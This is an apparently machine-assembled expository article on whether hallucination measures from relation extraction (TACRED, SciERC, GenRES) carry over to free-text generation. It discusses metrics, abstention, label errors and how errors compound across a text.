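# Does hallucination research based on classification error transfer to open-ended text generation?

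## What is being compared, and what would it mean for results to transfer?

Hallucination usually means language-model output that reads well but is false or unsupported. Researchers have studied it in two settings that look quite different. In a finite-label task, every answer must come from a fixed list. Examples include multiple choice and relation extraction, in which a model names the relation that a text states between two entities, such as "works for". In free text, the model chooses the wording, length and content, as when it writes a biography or explains a diagnosis. Finite-label tasks are easy to grade because a program only has to compare two labels. But most people encounter hallucination in free text, so it matters whether findings from finite-label tasks also hold there.

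### One fact in three forms

*Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) presented TACRED, a relation-extraction dataset. One of its sentences describes Irene Morgan Kirkaldy as "born and reared in Baltimore". The model receives the sentence with the person and the city marked, and has to return one label for the relation between them. The correct label is "city of birth", and any other label is an error.

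According to the dataset's project page at Stanford NLP, the list has 41 relation types and a no-relation label for pairs that fit none of them. Annotators gave that label to 79.5% of the examples. In one of these examples, a person named Baldwin says that JetBlue's chief executive, Dave Barger, is unavailable. The pair of Baldwin and "chief executive" gets the no-relation label because the title belongs to Barger.

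The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) argues that models hallucinate less often when they pick from pre-defined options, because the list leaves less room for fabrication. This is true of invention, since a model limited to 42 labels cannot make up a court case, but it can still assert a relation that the input sentence does not state.

Suppose we replace the sentence with a short question, such as "In which city was Kirkaldy born?" A model that answers "Gloucester, Virginia" is wrong, because that is where she died. Grading takes a little judgement, since the only reference answer is "Baltimore" and "Baltimore, Maryland" must also be accepted. Short answers fall between labels and free text because the wording is open but the content is a single fact.

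The last case is a request for a paragraph about Kirkaldy's life. Suppose a model writes that she was born in Baltimore in 1917, that she refused to give up her seat on a bus in North Carolina in 1944, and that she later took a master's degree in urban studies at Queens College. Everything is correct except the state. A claim is a single statement that can be checked as true or false by itself, and this passage contains at least five, one of them false. Nobody asked which state the bus was in, and no answer key lists it, so someone has to find the claim before it can be graded. A verifier is the person, program or model that then decides whether the claim has support. If the model had left out the birthplace, it could not have made an error about it.

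Models can also decline to answer, for example with "I don't know". This is called abstention. The no-relation label looks similar, but it is a definite claim about the sentence and can be wrong.

Abstention has a large effect on what a hallucination rate means, so the rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts and out of what total. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built largely at Meta, tested each of 13 models on 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 83% of them and got 48% of the rest wrong. Mistral-7B-Instruct refused 8% and got 81% of the rest wrong. Per hundred questions asked, Llama gave about 8 wrong answers and Mistral about 75, a far wider gap than the one between 48% and 81%. Yet Mistral also gave more correct answers, about 17 per hundred compared with Llama's 9, so it scores higher on plain accuracy.

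### Counting errors and catching them

For any one label in relation extraction, a true positive is a pair that both the model and the annotators give that label. A false positive is a pair that only the model gives the label, and a false negative is a pair that only the annotators give the label. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are right. It equals true positives divided by the sum of true and false positives. Recall is the share of the real cases that the model found. It equals true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives.

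The counts below come from a run in *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025). They ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on the scientific texts in the SciERC dataset without training it on the task.

| Label | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
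|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for | 186 | 198 | 357 | 48% | 34% |
| Evaluate for | 81 | 851 | 11 | 9% | 88% |

With "evaluate for", the model found nearly every real case but also applied the label wrongly 851 times. With "used for", it missed most of the real cases, and about half of its uses of the label were right. Researchers often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Yang and colleagues reserve the term "hallucination rate" for a different measure, the share of no-relation pairs to which the model assigns a relation (96.9% in this run).

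Precision transfers fairly well to free text, where it is the share of a text's claims that a verifier finds supported. Recall doesn't transfer well, because nobody can list every true claim that a biography of Kirkaldy might have contained. Bang and colleagues instead measure recall as the number of supported claims relative to a target of 32, so that a model can't score well by writing only two safe sentences.

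A detector scores how likely an output, or part of one, is to be hallucinated. One well-known detector, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings vary. Another kind uses a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes that score each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it. A name or date gets the highest score among its tokens.

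Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random hallucinated item above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple linear probe reached 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text.

For a detector, the "positive" is the hallucinated item, so a true positive is an error caught, not a correct answer. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are, but AUC does not. For example, a detector might flag 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If half of 1,000 claims are false, it raises 450 flags, and 400 of them are right. If only 50 are false, it raises 135 flags, and 40 are right. The AUC is the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the flags a user sees are wrong.

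### Which standard of truth?

The older definition of hallucination refers to a source. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define it as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source. Faithfulness is agreement with that source, and factuality is agreement with the world. If an article dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the summary contradicts its source, which Ji and colleagues call an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the article never mentions China, the hallucination is extrinsic, even though the claim may be true.

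Bang and colleagues keep both terms but change what extrinsic hallucination is measured against. In HalluLens, intrinsic hallucination is still inconsistency with the input. Extrinsic hallucination is now inconsistency with the model's training data, in cases that the input neither supports nor refutes. Factuality is defined separately as correctness against an established outside source, so a statement can be false without being a hallucination. For example, if a model's training data end in 2022 and it says that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but consistent with its training data. For a similar reason, Bang and colleagues class TruthfulQA, a widely used test of common misconceptions, as mainly a factuality benchmark, because models learn those misconceptions from text that people wrote.

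This distinction is clear but hard to apply, because hardly anyone outside an AI lab can search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Their extrinsic scores for real topics therefore measure agreement with Wikipedia on matters the model had a fair chance to learn.

Hallucination is also narrower than error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of error, so writing "Greatings" for "Greetings" is an error but not a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) also excludes bad planning. A web agent hallucinates if it reports clicking a button that does not exist, but not if it understands the page correctly and clicks the wrong button. Under this definition, an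 output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference, which can be as simple as a fixed answer key. A wrong relation label would therefore count as a hallucination even if some other relation does hold, although the rate Yang and colleagues use excludes this case.

Researchers agree on little of this. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. The term "confabulation" also has conflicting meanings. Kim and colleagues use it for a wrong answer when no rephrasing of the question corrects it or leads the model to express doubt. *Rethinking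 Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the term is used for random inventions, as opposed to persistent falsehoods.

Differences in what an answer is checked against complicate this comparison more than differences in terminology. The TACRED question about Kirkaldy tests faithfulness to the sentence. If the sentence had said she was born in Boston, "city of birth" would be the correct label for Boston, whatever the records show. A biography written from memory tests factuality. Because the two tasks differ in both answer format and standard of truth, someone comparing a model's scores on them can't tell which of these caused a difference.

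| | Judged against a supplied text | Judged against the world |
|---|---|---|
| Label from a list | Relation extraction | Multiple-choice trivia |
| Free text | Summary of an article | Biography from memory |

A fair test of format compares tasks in the same column, so that only the format differs. The most obvious comparison, relation extraction against biography, changes both the format and the column.

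Staying with a supplied document and answering factual questions from memory do seem to be different abilities. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks from Google, tests models on both. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on the document test and 57.1% on the memory test, while GPT-5 mini showed the reverse pattern, with 58.3% and 16.0%. But the document test calls for long responses and the memory test for single facts, so length may account for part of the reversal.

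### Four kinds of transfer

"Does it transfer?" is really four questions, and each needs its own evidence.

Score transfer means that models with better scores on closed tests also make fewer false claims in free text. HalluLens allows a rough check, although its closed test uses short questions rather than classification labels. Across its 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy on the short questions they attempted and the precision of their claims in long answers is about 0.62. It drops to about 0.49 when accuracy is measured over all short questions, including refusals. Short-question scores therefore carry some information about precision in long answers, but how much depends on how refusals are counted. Thirteen models, several of them closely related, are too few to support a stronger conclusion. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form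 Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) uses a tighter design that holds the facts constant, asking for the same facts singly and in groups of five. Where the results disagreed, the model had mostly been right on the single question and wrong in the long answer.

A detector transfers if it was built on one kind of output and still ranks hallucinated items above correct ones on the other. Transfer may work in only one direction. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long text worked well on short answers, but probes trained on short answers did not match them on long text.

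A remedy transfers if it reduces false claims in free text as well as errors on labelled answers. Yang and colleagues reduced the average hallucination rate across eight relation-extraction benchmarks to 7.9%, partly by trimming each sentence to the words that connect the two marked entities. That part of the method can't be applied to a biography written from memory, which has no marked entities and no sentence to trim. A model can abstain when unsure in either format but, as Bang and colleagues point out, abstaining adds no knowledge. Liu and colleagues ask, more generally, what is being measured when a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", and whether the result will hold elsewhere. A model can become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate about the world, because faithfulness is measured against the source text and accuracy against real-world facts.

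Theory transfer concerns causes and mathematical limits. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its error rate on the yes/no task of telling valid outputs from invalid ones. This links generation to classification, but the classifier in the proof judges whole outputs and does not choose among relation labels. Whether the bound is relevant to a relation-extraction score depends on the proof's assumptions, which no leaderboard tests.

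Some kinds of result could transfer while others do not. A lower bound on error may hold for every model without showing which model errs least, so the theory could transfer even if scores do not. A probe could detect the same internal signal behind a wrong label and a wrong sentence, even if the models that do best on labels write the worst biographies. A remedy might work in both settings simply by making models abstain more often, which would reduce false claims without making the models better informed.

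## How is hallucination counted in relation extraction?

### Relations asserted for unrelated pairs

The most direct measure is the hallucination rate that Yang and colleagues use, the share of no-relation pairs to which a model assigns a relation. It equals one minus recall on the no-relation label:

hallucination rate = false negatives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

The "positive" here is the no-relation label. A true positive is an unrelated pair that the model correctly labels as unrelated, and a false negative is an unrelated pair to which the model assigns a relation. In most other work, the positive is the predicted relation, so the same error is called a false positive.

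The SciERC test contains 1,475 unrelated pairs. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct labeled 45 of them unrelated and asserted a relation for the other 1,430, which is the 96.9% reported earlier. The prompt listed the no-relation label among the options, with an instruction to use it if no relationship existed. The model used that label only for those 45 pairs, so every use was correct.

A test of only related pairs would not have shown this. When Yang and colleagues ran the model on the 980 related pairs alone, without the no-relation label, its precision was 38.5%. When they added the unrelated pairs and the no-relation label, recall hardly changed, but precision fell to 16.2% because the number of wrongly applied relations rose from 576 to 1,955.

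Yang and colleagues' method, DEPTH, fine-tunes the same Qwen model to detect when no relation holds. Its hallucination rate averages 7.9% over eight datasets, compared with 80.7% for the untuned model given a short instruction and no examples. The untuned model's rate ranges from 55.6% on TACRED to 100% on NYT11, a set of sentences from the *New York Times*. Using a larger model doesn't help much on its own, since the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen still predicted a relation for 86.9% of the unrelated SciERC pairs.

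TACRED, TACREV and Re-TACRED are versions of the same dataset, so that dataset supplies three of the eight scores in each average. Over the other five datasets, the averages are 9.5% and 95.2%, which is a larger gap. But DEPTH trained on examples from each dataset before it was tested, and the untuned model did not. Part of what DEPTH learned is probably how each group of annotators distinguishes a weak relation from none.

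Yang and colleagues also report hallucination rates for three earlier methods, QA4RE, SUMASK and GPTRE, which run on older OpenAI models. These rates look unreliable because in 16 of the 24 results, the hallucination rate and the F1 score add up to exactly 100. On SciERC, for example, QA4RE has a hallucination rate of 48.3% and an F1 of 51.7%. This doesn't follow from the definitions, since the hallucination rate depends only on unrelated pairs, while F1 also depends on which relation a model picks for related ones. Those 16 rates may have been calculated as 100 minus F1. The comparison between DEPTH and untuned Qwen doesn't rely on them.

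### What the rate leaves out

A program that always answers "no relation" has a hallucination rate of 0%. On TACRED, it would also be correct about 79% of the time, although it would never find a relation.

On SciERC, DEPTH asserted a relation for 186 of the 1,475 unrelated pairs, compared with 1,430 for untuned Qwen, but its caution also made it miss relations. Its precision on the no-relation label was 79.1%, so about one in five of the pairs it called unrelated did have a relation according to the annotators. Those errors cover roughly 340 of the 980 related pairs, whereas untuned Qwen never called a related pair unrelated. DEPTH is still a much better extractor, with an F1 of 76.3% against Qwen's 17.3%, but the hallucination rate doesn't count the relations it missed.

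The rate also excludes wrong relations between related pairs. For example, if a text says that a metric evaluates a system, and a model labels the metric as "part of" the system, the model's hallucination rate stays the same.

*Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), a study of academic articles, avoids this problem by separating spurious, missing and wrong relations. The following counts for untuned Qwen on SciERC use the same three categories.

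| Error | Annotators' label | Model's answer | Number | Part of the hallucination rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious relation | No relation | Some relation | 1,430 | Yes |
| Missing relation | Some relation | No relation | 0 | No |
| Wrong relation | Some relation | A different relation | At least 525 | No |

The balance among spurious, missing and wrong relations differs from study to study. In the academic-article study, wrong relations were the rarest kind for every model. T5, an older model, produced more spurious relations than missing ones. In one example of a missing relation, the annotators had linked a German parser to the NEGRA corpus, a collection of texts, with the label "with-dataset". The model labeled the pair irrelevant and generated an explanation that the two phrases were independent of each other.

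Even researchers who count only false assertions can divide by different totals. For each relation, *ANCHOR-RE* (2026), which describes a system for extracting biomedical relations, divides the number of false positives by the number of negatives. A checking step lowered this rate for "part of" from 3.1% to 1.9%. Much of the gap between these percentages and 96.9% can come from the different denominators. In the run with the 96.9% hallucination rate, untuned Qwen has a false-positive rate of 36% for "evaluate for" (851 out of 2,363) if a negative is any SciERC pair that lacks the label in question. For "hyponym of", meaning "is a kind of", the rate is about 0.1% (3 out of 2,388).

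### When the model can name its own relation

Language models sometimes answer with a relation that isn't on the list of allowed relations. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (2026) counts every such answer as a false positive. Ignoring these answers would let a model produce any number of them without lowering its precision. Under the paper's rule, adding 20 invalid answers to 16 correct ones lowers precision from 100% to 44%.

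This is a sensible scoring rule, but an unlisted relation can be true. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023), in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence about the shooting of President Garfield. The reference answer listed the relation from Charles Guiteau to Garfield as "kill". GPT-3 answered that Garfield was "shot by" Guiteau, which matches the sentence but not the list.

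Aguda, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how much it matters whether the prompt lists the possible relations. They took entity pairs with the no-relation label from TACRED and from REFinD, a dataset of company financial reports with 22 relation types, and asked models about them using three kinds of prompt. The constrained prompt gave a list of relations to choose from, the semi-constrained prompt also let the model suggest something not on the list, and the open prompt gave no list. Every prompt allowed the model to answer that there was no relation and instructed it to reason step by step.

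The table shows GPT-4's results at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps its answers fairly consistent. Each figure is a share of all pairs tested.

| Prompt | What the rate counts | REFinD | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | Hallucinations | 0.04% | 15.47% |
| Semi-constrained | New relations | 9.75% | 28.08% |
| Open | New relations | 81.66% | 82.46% |

Annotators had marked all of these pairs as unrelated. When given the list of relations, GPT-4 almost never hallucinated on REFinD. Without the list, it named a relation for about 82% of the pairs in both datasets. Aguda and colleagues count these answers as new relations, meaning valid relations missing from the list, rather than as hallucinations. However, they relied mainly on automated measures and acknowledge that human evaluation would give a better picture of quality.

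Some of the new relations are surely valid, because 22 types can't cover every connection in a financial report. In one REFinD example, the model's reasoning suggested "owner of" or "shareholder of", but neither was an option. Other new relations may be vague or invented. As a partial check, Aguda and colleagues compared the relations GPT-4 had suggested in its reasoning under the constrained prompt with its answers under the semi-constrained one. GPT-4 itself judged the two similar in meaning in 62% of the REFinD cases, but only 11% of the TACRED cases. SBERT, a program that compares sentences by meaning, gave 34% and 4%. Even high agreement would show only that the model is consistent, not that the sentence supports the relation.

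GPT-4's 0.04% should not be compared with untuned Qwen's 96.9%. Next to their formula, Aguda and colleagues describe a hallucination as a relation that is incorrect or that the input doesn't support, but in an appendix they describe it as a relation from outside the list. Under the appendix's definition, a model that wrongly picks a listed relation for an unrelated pair has not hallucinated, whereas Yang and colleagues count that error as a hallucination.

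Aguda and colleagues mainly study what they call conservative bias. A model shows this bias when, in its reasoning, it names a suitable relation that isn't on the list, but then answers "no relation". They report that conservative bias occurs twice as often as hallucination, but the two rates have different denominators in their formulas. The hallucination rate is a share of all pairs, while the conservative-bias rate is a share of only the "Hobson's choice" answers, in which the model picks "no relation" as the least bad option. Multiplying the conservative-bias rate by the share of pairs that get Hobson's choice answers makes it a share of all pairs too, as shown here for GPT-4 with the constrained prompt at a temperature of 0.2.

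| Rate | REFinD | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| Hobson's choice answers, out of all pairs | 57.72% | 1.23% |
| Conservative bias, out of Hobson's choice answers | 1.14% | 7.99% |
| Conservative bias, out of all pairs | 0.66% | 0.10% |
| Hallucination, out of all pairs | 0.04% | 15.47% |

Conservative bias is much more common than hallucination on REFinD, but on TACRED hallucination is more than a hundred times as common as conservative bias. Hallucination is more common in nine of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and temperature that Aguda and colleagues tested with the constrained prompt.

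This conversion may be wrong, because one sentence in the results describes the 57% figure as a share of the conservative answers, which conflicts with the formula. If the published conservative-bias rates are shares of all pairs, conservative bias is more common than hallucination in seven of the twelve combinations. Neither reading supports a general ratio of two to one, and GPT-4 hallucinated more on TACRED under both.

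Aguda and colleagues also conclude that the two rates move in opposite directions, so models that hallucinate less become more conservative. The evidence for this is mixed. On TACRED, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered both rates for both GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

It isn't clear that conservative bias is an error, because every pair in the study has the no-relation label, so the cautious answer is correct according to the dataset. Aguda and colleagues regard the bias as lost information, but it would count as a success under Yang and colleagues' rate.

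It is easier to judge whether a model is too cautious when annotators did find something to label. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compares human and model labels for Bengali social media posts, another task with a finite set of labels. The models gave a fallback answer such as "no" to about 80% of the 46 posts that people had labelled hateful, and to 75% of the 35 posts that people had labelled sarcastic. Language models choosing from a list therefore don't always assert too much, as untuned Qwen did, but can err in either direction depending on the model and the task.

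### Are the reference labels right?

All of these rates depend on the annotators' labels being correct. If annotators overlook a relation and a model finds it, the model appears to have hallucinated.

Wadhwa and colleagues asked crowd workers to check outputs from earlier models that exact matching had counted as false positives. For GPT-3, the workers judged 51.67% of these outputs to be correct on ADE, a dataset of drug side effects, and 50.27% on CoNLL, a dataset with relations such as "work for" and "live in". For a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5 on a *New York Times* dataset, they judged 36.9% to be correct. One ADE sentence describes a patient who developed severe breathlessness (dyspnea) after an injection of goserelin acetate. Doctors attributed the breathlessness to a flare-up of the disease. The reference listed only "flare" as the side effect, so exact matching counted GPT-3's answer,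 "severe dyspnea", as false.

The problem lies in the labels and the matching rule, not in the models, which are long out of date. The effects of the labels and the rule are hard to separate here because GPT-3 wrote out its own relations, and some of its answers differed from the reference only in wording. A model that picks a label for a given pair of entities can't be marked wrong for wording, so these percentages don't carry over directly to the hallucination rate on TACRED or SciERC.

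In *Kastor*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with small models trained to extract facts about people, such as birth dates and aliases, from Wikipedia abstracts. The reference facts came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and had already gone through a round of correction. An annotator checked each remaining false positive against the text.

| Training | Real errors | Correct facts missing from the reference | Share that were correct |
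|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 198 | 95 | 32% |
| New design | 27 | 28 | 52% |
| New design, corrected training data | 33 | 70 | 68% |

The counts, averaged over ten models of each kind, suggest that incomplete labels lower the measured performance of good models the most. As real errors become rarer, missing labels account for a larger share of the remaining false positives. However, the evidence comes from a single annotator and concerns properties of one person, not relations between two entities.

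Ringwald and colleagues also sorted the real errors into types. The newer models seldom invented a value outright. More often they added to one that was partly in the text, for example by giving a full date of birth when the abstract supported only the year. Ringwald and colleagues list this as "abusive completion", separately from hallucination, although the added day and month are as unsupported as an invented value.

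The share of false alarms is lower in other settings. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) examined 104 apparent false positives in biomedical concept recognition, a related task in which a model lists the concepts that a passage mentions. The passage supported 17.3% of them. Most of the rest were real errors in which the model had turned a partial clue into a broader claim.

Researchers have tried to add the missing relations, most persistently in DocRED, a dataset of relations across whole documents. After two other projects had added some, *Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) added between 28% and 50% more relations, depending on the part of the dataset. Many of these additions come from rules. For example, if the labels record that one person is another's child, a rule can add that the second is the first's parent. Others come from language models, and Heng and colleagues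 kept these only when five annotators all agreed.

The choice of reference labels can change a model's score a great deal, especially when the model has learned to produce relations that one set of labels lacks. AutoRE is an extraction model that was trained on the expanded data. On the same test documents, its precision was 47.5% with the older labels and 65.9% with the expanded ones. The same rules had expanded both the training data and the test labels, so AutoRE had learned to produce the kind of relation missing from the older labels. A version trained on the older data had nearly the same precision with both sets, 65.6% with the older labels and 66.6% with the expanded ones.

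Adding labels to a dataset can also add conflicts between them. *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* compared DocRED with its first major revision on 998 documents, looking for relations that should have a single value but had several. Excluding harmless cases, such as two names for the same thing, it found 17 conflicts in the original and 61 in the revision.

Missing labels can make correct extractions count as hallucinations. If 5% of the pairs marked as unrelated really do have a listed relation, a perfect extractor would have a hallucination rate of 5%, and a model could score lower only by reproducing the annotators' omissions. Missing labels can't explain a rate of 96.9%, but they could explain a good part of DEPTH's remaining 7.9%. DEPTH scores 3.6% on TACRED but 9.7% on Re-TACRED, a rebuilt version in which about 63% of pairs have the no-relation label instead of 79%. The labels are probably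 part of the reason for this difference, although DEPTH was also trained separately on each version.

### Scoring extraction without a fixed list

An open prompt has no list of relation labels to match against, so the output has to be scored differently. *GenRES* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes five scores for this case. The model outputs a set of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The paper's example is a sentence about Marie Curie winning the Nobel Prize in Physics for her work with her husband, Pierre. When the model is given a fixed list of relations and a marked pair of entities, the answer is the single label "spouse". An open prompt can produce seven triples, including "Marie Curie, is married to, Pierre". Exact matching would reject this triple because "is married to" and "spouse" are different strings.

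| Score | What it is meant to capture | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Factualness | Support in the source text | Supported triples ÷ all extracted triples |
| Completeness | Coverage of the reference | Reference triples with a close match ÷ all reference triples |
| Uniqueness | Lack of repetition | Pairs of extracted triples that are not near-duplicates ÷ all such pairs |
| Granularity | Triples that state one thing each | Average of e⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of further splits possible |
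| Topical similarity | The same mix of topics as the source | e⁻ᴷ, where K measures how far the two topic mixes diverge |

Jiang and colleagues turn each triple into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and count two triples as close if their similarity is at least 0.95. A triple's granularity score is 1 if it can't be split, 0.37 with one possible split, and 0.14 with two. They use a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, to determine how far a triple can be split and to verify factualness.

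Factualness is the score closest to a hallucination measure. One minus factualness is the share of the model's extracted triples that the text doesn't support. This share is therefore calculated over the triples the model extracted, not over pairs that annotators fixed in advance. A model could score well on factualness by extracting a single obvious fact, which the completeness score is meant to detect.

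Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct on NYT10m, another dataset of *New York Times* text, under three conditions. In the closed condition, the model received the entity pair and a list of relations. In the semi-open condition, it received lists of relation types and entity types but had to find the pairs itself. In the open condition, it received only the text.

| Measure | Closed | Semi-open | Open | Reference labels |
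|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples per item | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Exact-match F1 | 27.5 | 6.5 | 0.0 | n/a |
| Factualness | 72.3 | 33.7 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Completeness | 62.3 | 20.3 | 53.4 | 100 |

The verifier found support for 84.0% of the open output's triples, almost the same share as for the reference labels, even though the output looks worthless by exact matching. The labels score so low partly because some are simply wrong, such as an entry that treats the mining company Barrick Gold as a person who lived in Toronto.

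Jiang and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of relations can itself cause hallucinations. For example, the closed version linked the businessman Peter Munk to Toronto with the relation "place founded", which was on the list but had no support in the text. In the closed version, 27.7% of triples were unsupported, compared with 16.0% in the open version. On CDR, a set of medical abstracts about chemicals and diseases, the shares were 35.6% in the closed version and 3.2% in the open one.

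The effect may be real, but this comparison can't establish its size. In the open version the model chooses which facts to extract, so it can keep to the easy ones, while the closed version requires an answer for every pair. The semi-open version did worst on both datasets, so factualness doesn't rise steadily as the constraints loosen. The same model also did both the extraction and the verification, and it may be more likely to accept its own phrasing. Human annotators agreed with one another on factualness 82.7% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often the verifier agreed with them.

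*LLM4RE* (Swarup, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used GenRES in a much larger set of experiments because exact matching gave such poor results on open output. It kept topical similarity, uniqueness and completeness but dropped granularity and factualness, the only one of the five scores that measures unsupported statements. One reason for dropping them was that a language-model verifier can change its decisions after small changes to the prompt.

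### What the rates measure

In the earlier TACRED sentence, Baldwin says that JetBlue's chief executive is unavailable. TACRED labels the pair "Baldwin" and "chief executive" as having no relation, so a model that answers "title" has hallucinated by Yang and colleagues' count. With an open prompt, a model might answer "spoke about". The sentence supports this answer, so GenRES should count it as factual. Both answers link the same two phrases, but TACRED only has a label for "title".

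These rates measure how often a model claims a relation where the annotators, using their own list of relations and their own idea of what counts, recorded none. This matters a great deal to someone who is filling a database that uses the same label scheme. The rates are much less informative about a generated biography, because a request for one supplies neither the pairs of entities to consider nor the relations to choose from, and the model can make false claims of kinds that no relation list includes.

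## What changes when the answer is free text instead of a label?

No answer key can list everything that a biography might truthfully say, so a grader has to look for support for each claim in the text. The result then depends on where the grader looks. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,923 prompts for nine kinds of task and uses a single source of truth for each kind. For example, its program looks up every package imported in generated code in the public index of Python packages, and the title of every scientific reference in the database Semantic Scholar. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that a different source could lead to different verdicts. A reference also passes as long as it exists, even if it doesn't support the point it was cited for. They leave that kind of error to future work.

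### Wording, precision and hedges

Even short answers can be worded in different ways, so grading them takes judgement. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Models answer without documents or search tools and are told in the prompt that declining is better than answering wrongly. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A language model grades the answers.

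| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| Not certain without checking a source | Not attempted |

Free text leaves the level of precision to the model, so a model can avoid errors by being vague. In an article about steelmaking, "about 25" would be an acceptable figure because nobody asked for a decimal place. Similarly, "Kirkaldy was born in the early twentieth century" is less likely to be false than "Kirkaldy was born in 1917", but it tells the reader less. If both sentences are true, a count of false claims scores them the same.

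Hedges cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a model writes that Kirkaldy "may have been born in Gloucester, Virginia". A grader who ignores the hedge will mark this false, and one who takes it literally may let it pass. Relation extraction avoids the problem because its list of relations contains "city of birth" but not "possibly city of birth".

### From claims to whole texts

In relation extraction, each item has one answer, so the share of wrong answers equals the share of items with an error. A biography contains many claims, so the share of biographies with an error can be much higher than the share of claims that are false. If each of *n* claims has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in the text is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 claims and a 5% error rate per claim, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

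| Claims in the text | Chance of at least one error, at 5% per claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

To bring the figure for 20-claim texts back down to 5%, a model would have to get only about one claim in 390 wrong.

All of this assumes that errors are independent. Without that assumption, we can infer little from a 5% claim error rate about how many texts contain an error. If 100 texts make 20 claims each and 100 of those 2,000 claims are false, the false claims could all be in 5 texts or spread across all 100.

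| Where the 100 false claims are | Texts with an error |
|---|---|
| In five texts that are false from start to finish | 5% |
| Scattered independently | 64% |
| One in every text | 100% |

Errors probably cluster somewhat, because a language model produces each word based on what it has already written. If an early sentence describes another activist instead of Kirkaldy, much of what follows will also be about the wrong person.

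Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, provide some evidence that hallucinated passages cluster in certain responses. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages. By their counts, Llama-2-7B produced 1,832 such passages in 2,145 responses. If the passages had fallen at random, about 57% of the responses would have contained at least one, but only 47% did. The other three models, Mistral-7B and two larger versions of Llama-2, show the same pattern, with gaps of 11 to 22 percentage points. Part of the clustering may reflect harder tasks and longer responses, which give a model more opportunities to go wrong.

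Snel and Oh measured a model's uncertainty at each token by its entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. Hallucinated passages typically run to six to eight tokens. In their main result, entropy separated the first hallucinated token from correct ones with an AUC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens the AUC was only slightly above 0.5. Once the model has started a false name, it finishes the name about as confidently as it writes anything else. The models were small and old, and the result covers only dependence within a phrase. Researchers use successive questions to test whether one false claim makes the next more likely.

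### Padding and omission

A model writing free text selects which claims to make, so it can lower its claim error rate without removing any errors. Suppose a biography has 10 claims and 2 are false, for an error rate of 20%. If the model adds 10 safe claims, such as that Baltimore is in Maryland, then 2 of 20 claims are false and the error rate falls to 10%, but the reader still sees both false claims.

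Measuring recall against a target number of claims, as Bang and colleagues do, discourages very short answers but not padding, since safe statements count as much as informative ones. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues present ICAT, which verifies each claim and also compares the claims with the aspects of the topic that the text ought to cover. This makes padding less rewarding, but a person or program has to specify those aspects, which brings back part of the answer key that free text was supposed to lack.

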